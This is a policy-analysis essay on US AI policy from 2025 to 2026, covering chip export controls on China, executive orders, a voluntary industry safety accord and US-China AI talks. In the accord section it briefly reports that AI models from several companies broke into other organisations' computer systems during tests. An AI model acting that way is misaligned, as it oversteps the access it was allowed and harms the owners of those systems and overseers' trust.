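Huawei's chip looks close to the H200 on processing and is well ahead of the H20, but it moves data to and from memory a third more slowly than the H200, at 3.2 terabytes per second against 4.8. By late 2025 the H20 was hardly "one step ahead" of Chinese chips, though Moolenaar's point about quantity still applied. By Lutnick's logic, America would soon have to offer China a stronger chip.

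### The diffusion rule and the H20

In Biden's last week in office, his officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and controlled exports of some models' weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule burdened companies and insulted the "dozens of countries" placed in the second tier. The same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

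Dropping the rule left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries, "very likely at scale" (GMA Network). An industry source put the number of chips at perhaps hundreds of thousands (The Next Web, *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia’s top chips reach Chinese*).

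BIS (2026) did not spell out until a year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026, that the licence requirement for such companies was older than Biden's rule and still applied. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, but if it is roughly right, this gap may have given Chinese companies more computing power than the much-debated licensed sales.

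The administration had meanwhile reversed itself on the H20. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because buyers might use it in a supercomputer there. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result, according to the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. This is good evidence that Trump's officials meant what they said about denying chips to China, since they were willing to hurt one of America's most valuable companies to do it.

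The restriction lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that sales would soon resume, and Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China (Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025)). He also stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. But the chip was the same one the administration had restricted in April, and just as useful in a supercomputer, whereas China was now willing to offer more in return. In August the administration also set a price for Nvidia, 15% of the revenue from these sales.

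The speaker on Dailymotion complained that Biden had allowed unlimited H20 sales and that the people who approved this objected only when Trump agreed to it. He has a point about their inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether the sales were wise.

### Blackwell refused, the H200 approved

That autumn the administration treated another export control as something to trade. On 29 September BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by companies already on it, and Kessler said the bureau was "closing the loopholes". Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year under a trade deal with Beijing, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. China suspended its new limits on rare-earth exports in return.

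Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip, saying "We will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips, as quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (2025).

On 8 December 2025, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the previous generation, Hopper, to vetted Chinese customers. He announced this on social media and said he had told Xi, who "responded positively". He wrote that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The government's share rose to 25% (The Express Tribune, 2025).

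According to Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips, which would have given away too much, and selling nothing, which would have helped Huawei. Trump promised to "keep America's lead in AI" and pointed out that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have its successor, Rubin.

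That is close to the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had abandoned for advanced chips in 2022. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Action Plan, which five months earlier had called for denying adversaries computing power and for allies not to sell China what American companies couldn't.

Trump also attacked Biden for making companies build "degraded" products that nobody wanted (The National, 2025). The H20 was one of those products, but Trump's commerce secretary had argued in July that China should have it.

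### The 2026 licences and the halted sales

BIS had always been able to license the H200, but it presumed that it would refuse. From 15 January 2026 it decided case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets these main conditions:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
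- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory checks that the chip is no faster than the seller claims, but not what anyone might build with it. The testing was probably also a way to collect a tariff on the chips. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them in America brings them through US customs, and Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff the day after BIS released the rule (Mayer Brown (2026)).

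The cap on volume matters more than any technical limit. Carnegie thought the real question was whether China got a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate of about 2 million H200s sold in the United States, which would allow China about 1 million under the cap. That is roughly half of what the Institute for Progress expected China to buy without limits, but still a great deal of computing power for a country the United States was trying to stay ahead of.

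The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes a disagreement among Chinese commentators over whether to buy the H200. Supporters thought it would speed up Chinese AI, while sceptics feared it would make China dependent on American chips again. The sceptics' best evidence was the April 2025 ban on the H20, which showed how quickly Washington could withdraw a chip. The ban had therefore damaged the policy of encouraging that dependence before the policy began.

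Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped and left China's data centres out of its next forecast (Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that there were no plans for more shipments, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The sales had been only about 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue, as 黃 (2026) noted in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, so Nvidia could afford to lose them. The halt is a bigger problem for a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips, because customers who don't know when the next shipment will come have good reason to try Huawei.

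The effort to win market share went more smoothly outside China. In July 2026 BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence. In September Lutnick was still calling the worldwide success of the American technology stack an "incredibly important part of my portfolio", according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026).

### The restrictions of 16 November 2026

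A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. This includes Blackwell chips, which nobody may sell to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls. BIS acted against it on 16 November 2026, the day before Kress spoke.

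The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, far less than developers use to train the biggest models, so the rule should also cover much smaller projects. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing among several buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

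The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five friendly countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Officials thought these countries posed a higher risk of passing chips on. The rule also formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule, including its worldwide licensing and its control on model weights.

The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter controls since 2022, though "in fits and starts". The H200 is a very large exception, because its performance is almost ten times the threshold at which US controls begin.

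BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bureaus don't usually attribute their rules to others, so this was probably a sign that the Commerce Department had lost an argument. A week earlier, Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

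Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. He said that relations with China were very good and that he understood "both sides" of the dispute, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His remark is unusually direct evidence that relations with China affected how strictly his officials enforced the controls. But those relations didn't always determine what officials did, since they issued the new rule on the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

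### Safety and the price of a chip

Trump's officials seldom argued for chip restrictions on safety grounds. A government worried about dangerous AI could have good reason to restrict chips, because if fewer developers can train frontier models, there are fewer to watch and fewer chances for one to make a catastrophic mistake. But officials stopped the H20 over a supercomputer and approved the H200 for the sake of jobs and taxpayers. BIS justified its January rule by the need to maintain "technological superiority", and its November rule was meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

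Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the November rule with growing concern about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design. Officials may have shared that concern, but the connection is Johnson's interpretation, and the aim he quotes from the rule is about who gets to train the models.

Biden's officials also left safety out when they justified their chip controls in 2022, citing China's military and police instead. The two administrations differed in what they would accept in exchange for loosening the controls. Biden's officials refused in 2024 to relax them in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, while Trump's relaxed them in 2025 as part of a deal over magnets and charged Nvidia a share of the sales.

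## AI risk in domestic policy, December 2025 to December 2026

On 11 December 2025, three days after approving H200 sales to China, Trump signed an order meant to stop American states from each writing their own AI rules. Less than a year later, his officials were agreeing with six AI companies on dates for hiring safety auditors. Risk had begun to return to domestic policy before Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue, and events inside the United States explain its return better than diplomacy does.

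### The order against state AI laws

Some Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws by attaching a moratorium to must-pass bills. They failed, and Trump turned to an executive order, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues recount in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025).

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) opens by linking US leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". It argues that America must dominate, that a patchwork of state rules gets in the way, and that the country therefore needs one national framework that is "minimally burdensome", in the words of National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

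The AI Action Plan had already made clear that China was the main rival, but the argument against state AI laws depends less on that rivalry than it seems to. JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order* lists the order's complaints about these laws: they are costly to comply with, they force ideological bias into models, and some of them regulate beyond the state's own borders. None of these complaints depends on competition with China, which only makes them urgent by turning an argument about who should write the rules into a question of national strength. It also doesn't follow that the national rules should be light, since strict ones would end the patchwork of state laws just as well.

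An executive order can't override state law by itself. That takes Congress, or an agency acting within its powers, so Trump used his order to put pressure on states. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to take states to court over their AI laws. Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes other steps. One would attach conditions to the remaining money in a federal broadband programme, favouring states whose AI laws suited the administration.

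In the order, Trump also told regulators to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state laws. He had cancelled Biden's reporting duties for the largest models, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, had filled part of the gap. A federal standard could have restored such duties nationwide or replaced California's with weaker ones. The order left this open, so it was an attack on state control more than on disclosure. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress proposals for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

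### Claude Mythos and the June order

In spring 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed officials. A model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws is a danger to banks and power companies, because many of them use old software that is hard to patch quickly.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. Its text was almost identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The timing suggests a response to Mythos, but the stated reason is the more general one that advanced models "introduce new national security considerations" (quoted in DLA Piper, *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order*, 2026).

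The order gave the committee responsible for national security computer systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of those systems, and called for protecting other government networks and critical infrastructure. It also brought the secretaries of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Homeland Security into a new process for measuring what frontier models can do, and told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release.

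The most likely reason for including the Treasury is that officials feared attacks on banks. The department has little to do with testing software, but it helps supervise the banking system. Its role also gave Bessent a formal part in domestic policy on AI risk in the same year that he led preparations for talks with Beijing.

Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. That is fair compared with Trump's first sixteen months, but Biden's 2024 memorandum had asked for similar voluntary tests, so the order looks more like a return to earlier policy. The difference was the rank of those involved, who now included three cabinet secretaries and the National Security Agency.

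The order did not give officials power over a model's release. It expressly ruled out any licensing or advance approval of AI models, as Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. If testers found that a new model could break into banks, the order would let officials warn the banks and ask the developer to wait, but it would give them no new power to require a delay.

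Trump justified the order both as a security measure and as a way to win. He opens *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) by crediting America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A few lines later, he promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The policy statement that follows covers "external threats" and theft by adversaries, but does not mention a model causing harm without being told to.

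The order came about three months before the agreement with Beijing, so the agreement can't have caused it, though preparations for the talks may have overlapped with the drafting of the order.

The government kept the framework confidential, so outsiders could not judge how good the tests were. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. They thanked him for trying to advance AI in an "innovative and safe manner", but objected to a secret process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. CAISI likewise had a habit of not publishing its evaluations of American models, though it published those of Chinese ones.

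### The accord of 29 September 2026

Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported four cases, and OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and adds that local anger about data centres had become a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections on 3 November.

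On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House later listed under its parent, SpaceX. The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it recommends for companies training and deploying frontier models:

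1. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. They would cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. A team inside the company would check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls as well.
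4. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. According to the accord, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The first layer changes the administration's account of AI risk the most, because it covers a danger that comes from the model itself rather than from an enemy using it. On the third marker, the risks named, the accord is closer to Biden's 2023 order than anything Trump had signed before, although a model that breaks into a stranger's computer because it misjudged its task is not quite the deceptive system that order described.

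The justification changed too. None of the four layers depends on a rival, and Trump described the accord to reporters as "a form of protection". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the more commercial argument, as Sullivan and von der Leyen had, that safety "is how trust is earned". The accord therefore comes closer than the June order to treating safety as valuable in itself. But it is slightly weaker evidence of Trump's own views, because six companies with their own reasons for wanting public trust also signed it.

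### Trump's preference for self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal duties. The comparison overstates the accord's force, because nobody can go to court when a company neglects it, as people can when a government breaks its constitution.

Trump was open about not wanting to go further. That morning he had promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and after the signing he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members.

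Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

Self-policing works only if executives heed warnings from their own staff. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord recommends might not have helped, because people inside the company had already warned executives. The outside auditor and the independent board committee address this problem better, provided that executives can't ignore them too.

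Biden's order had required companies to send test results to the government, but under the accord the auditors report to the company's own board. Directors can overrule executives, which the officials who received the test results could not do, but directors also answer to shareholders who want the next model released on time.

### The task force and its deadlines

Trump assigned the follow-up to a new task force. It had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", and it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning was much sterner than anything Trump had said in September,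 but the accord provided no penalty to enforce it.

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the details:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

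The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check, which is a little odd but could work if the auditors help write the standards. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and the phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company may set its own standards. Financial auditors also work for the companies they inspect, but they apply public accounting rules and can face penalties for signing false accounts. The accord has no equivalent rules or penalties, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding".

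The dates are still an improvement on September, because outsiders can use them to check whether the companies kept their promises. The White House also said the auditors' job was to "monitor model safety", using the word "safety", which Lutnick had removed from AISI's name eighteen months earlier.

### What "Super Intelligence" changes in law

Trump signed a second document on 29 September, Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any setting the order covers, according to a passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

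The order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

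The reasons for the new name concerned prestige, rather than whether AI is dangerous or who is winning. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House complained that the old name implied a mere copy of human thinking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and that "super" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

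The name may still make risk harder to discuss. AI companies and researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, the subject of some of their gravest warnings. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to let it take over running society. In federal usage, the same word now covers an email spam filter, so an official who wanted to repeat Wang's warning would need another term for the system he described.

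Trump himself came close to the older meaning on 4 December, the day after the task force set its deadlines. While explaining why he liked the new name, he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This warning was mild and passing, but he had named no danger in the technology in his remarks on DeepSeek in January 2025.

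## The diplomatic record: from rejecting global AI rules to a dialogue with China

In September 2025, American officials told the United Nations that they rejected global governance of AI. A year later they agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because they had mostly objected to rule-making by international bodies, and they continued to reject that after the talks with Beijing began.

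### The United Nations, September 2025

Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the only cause he asked other countries to join was ending the development of biological weapons. He promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as quoted in *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025), from Foreign Policy Blogs.

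This was potentially a large change, because the United States had opposed mechanisms for checking compliance with that treaty for more than two decades. But Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary on biological weapons policy, found "little substance" in what he said. He did not explain what information the system would examine, who would run it or how a country could contest a false alarm. Better AI would not answer these questions, and whether everyone could trust the system depends on the answers.

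Kratsios spoke in the Security Council the next day. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently wreck its future, as an "ideological fixation", grouping it with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On the third marker, the risks named, this went further than anything in the AI Action Plan, which had left out AI systems that escape human control but had not explicitly rejected such fears.

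The General Assembly then opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meant to align countries' rules. Axios (2025) pointed out that the American position could leave the United States with no part in any global agreement on handling an AI disaster.

American officials had a reason to distrust the UN. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken America's lead in AI and gain influence. The AI Action Plan had responded to the same worry by proposing that the US argue for its positions inside such bodies. CSIS thinks Kratsios instead wanted to minimise the role of international bodies, which would leave China with less opposition within them.

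The administration was willing to use AI to enforce international rules on weapons, as Trump had proposed, but it rejected international rules on AI itself, as Kratsios had. The United States took both positions in a single statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, saying that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" and that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements".

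### Busan and New Delhi

Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, their first meeting since his return to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) covers the results in enough detail to mention sorghum and hardwood logs, but not AI. Its technology items are about supply, such as rare earths, older types of chips and the one-year suspension of an American export blacklist rule. The two men may have talked about AI risk in private, but if they did, the White House chose not to report it.

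Kratsios led the American delegation to the next global AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he said on 20 February, adding that the administration had said so many times before, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. He argued that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would keep AI from leading to a brighter future, as Common Dreams also reported. He had used nearly the same phrase in New York five months earlier, so this was a settled position, consistent with the administration's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. As reported, he did not rule out bilateral talks in either speech.

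### Beijing, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing in mid-May, the first visit to China by an American president since his own in 2017. Before the summit, The Decoder reported that the two governments were considering formal talks on AI. On 14 May, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

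Bessent was thinking about banks because the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American ones fix software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. He wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", treating safety as a goal in itself, whereas Vance had described it in Paris as something that slowed builders down.

Criminal and terrorist use of AI is the easiest danger for rival governments to talk about, because both want to protect their banks and can discuss it without admitting anything about their own hackers. But a protocol limited to these uses would leave out what the two states do with AI themselves. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, which several leading Chinese companies publish, because a developer can't cut off suspicious users once they have downloaded the weights.

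The delegations evidently did not sign anything on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes two new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef. It also mentions poultry but not AI, and the White House would hardly have left out an agreement that important. Neither government seems to have published Bessent's protocol since.

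Bessent also told CNBC that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and "then roll those out to the world". He seems to have wanted common practices worldwide, provided that Americans wrote them, which complicates the claim that the administration opposed global rules. In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that a State Department official had expressed a similar view. According to Nextgov, the White House objected to giving international organisations authority over standards that China and Russia could help to shape.

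### Washington, September 2026

The real negotiation took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng for economic talks, and the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

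China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism. The Americans refused to discuss export controls at that meeting, but now AI risk was on the agenda of the officials who negotiate trade.

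#### What Trump said that week

Trump spent the same week opposing new restrictions on AI. Earlier in September he had called fears about AI a hoax. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. On the morning of 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) presents these remarks alongside the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting.

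In that account, Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and keep it under human control, which goes further than leaving AI exactly where it is. According to the ministry, Trump also said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning. The ministry's quotation is weak evidence of what Trump thought, because a foreign ministry chooses which of a guest's polite remarks to publish. His post is better evidence because he wrote it himself.

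The Department of Justice can prosecute an American who uses AI to commit fraud. It can do much less about a hacker in another country. If a model breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to, the department can do nothing, except perhaps pursue its developer afterwards. Governments would want a warning system for the last two cases.

#### What the two governments announced

Late on 25 September the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit. Beijing released its own list of eight results, which Xinhua printed in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh on the list, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The table compares the two texts, with quotations from the fact sheet taken from Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree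 to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

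The two governments' accounts match on everything of substance, unlike their accounts after Geneva, so the agreement to create a dialogue and a channel is the best-established fact in this part of the record. They differ only on what to call AI. The White House announced that Xi had accepted Trump's new term, but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the White House reported a Chinese concession that Beijing did not confirm.

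The agreement is also compatible with Trump's refusal of new guardrails. He had said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and nothing he agreed to would reduce it. Exchanging views and having a telephone line don't restrict what companies can train or release.

Kratsios wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" or a "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. On the fifth marker, joint rules with China, the administration had begun AI talks with Beijing but had not changed its 2025 position on rules.

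On 28 September China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the country was ready to continue the dialogue but also wanted a central role for the UN, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In October, about four weeks after Kratsios had warned against drifting towards global governance, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the US should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

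### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York, eight days before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

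The offer on testing is the most surprising part, because at Bletchley the United States had discussed testing only with friendly governments and companies. If American and Chinese evaluators compared methods, Trump would have gone further with Beijing on testing than Biden had. Without handing over a model or its results, they could explain, for example, how they tell whether a model is only repeating textbook material or could help someone make a weapon. Even this carries a risk, because a detailed test for dangerous knowledge gives the other side some idea of what to look for.

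But Bessent said only that he expected such an exchange, and he warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China and that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He also predicted a growing need for "new areas of risk management" as the technology advances. He was treating risk as something that will grow with the models, an idea Kratsios had shown little patience for a year earlier. On the second marker, China's role, Bessent presented the country as both a rival and a partner in reducing risk, much as Biden's officials had.

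### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The Chinese account, a Xinhua report reprinted by Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes one sentence on AI from each leader. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". Trump wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, only when reporting his words.

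The White House does not appear to have issued a fact sheet on the Shenzhen meeting, as it did after the three earlier meetings. The American account comes mainly from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

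If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding is much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. One of Bessent's two sentences covers any military decision, while the other covers only major actions. "Involved" could describe both an officer who studies each target for an hour and one who approves two hundred targets with a single click. It is also unclear whether a ship's defences could still fire automatically at incoming missiles when waiting for a person might mean losing the ship.

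China has not contradicted Bessent, but its account of the meeting doesn't confirm what he said. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to cover military AI, but he had used almost the same words in September, before anyone spoke of a military understanding. The White House included the Lima commitment in its official readout, whereas the only source for Shenzhen is Bessent's recollection on television. Nine days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in its headline that neither side had explained how this would work.

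Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but competition does seem relevant to it. Armed forces want AI partly because it is faster than people, so a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Each side therefore has a reason to suspect the other of cheating, and an outsider can't easily tell by watching a drone whether a person approved its target. Although a promise that the other side could check would be a stronger restraint, this one may still be worth having because it gives officers on both sides a rule to cite when somebody proposes removing the human.

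In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ten days earlier, he had called for managing risk together with China.

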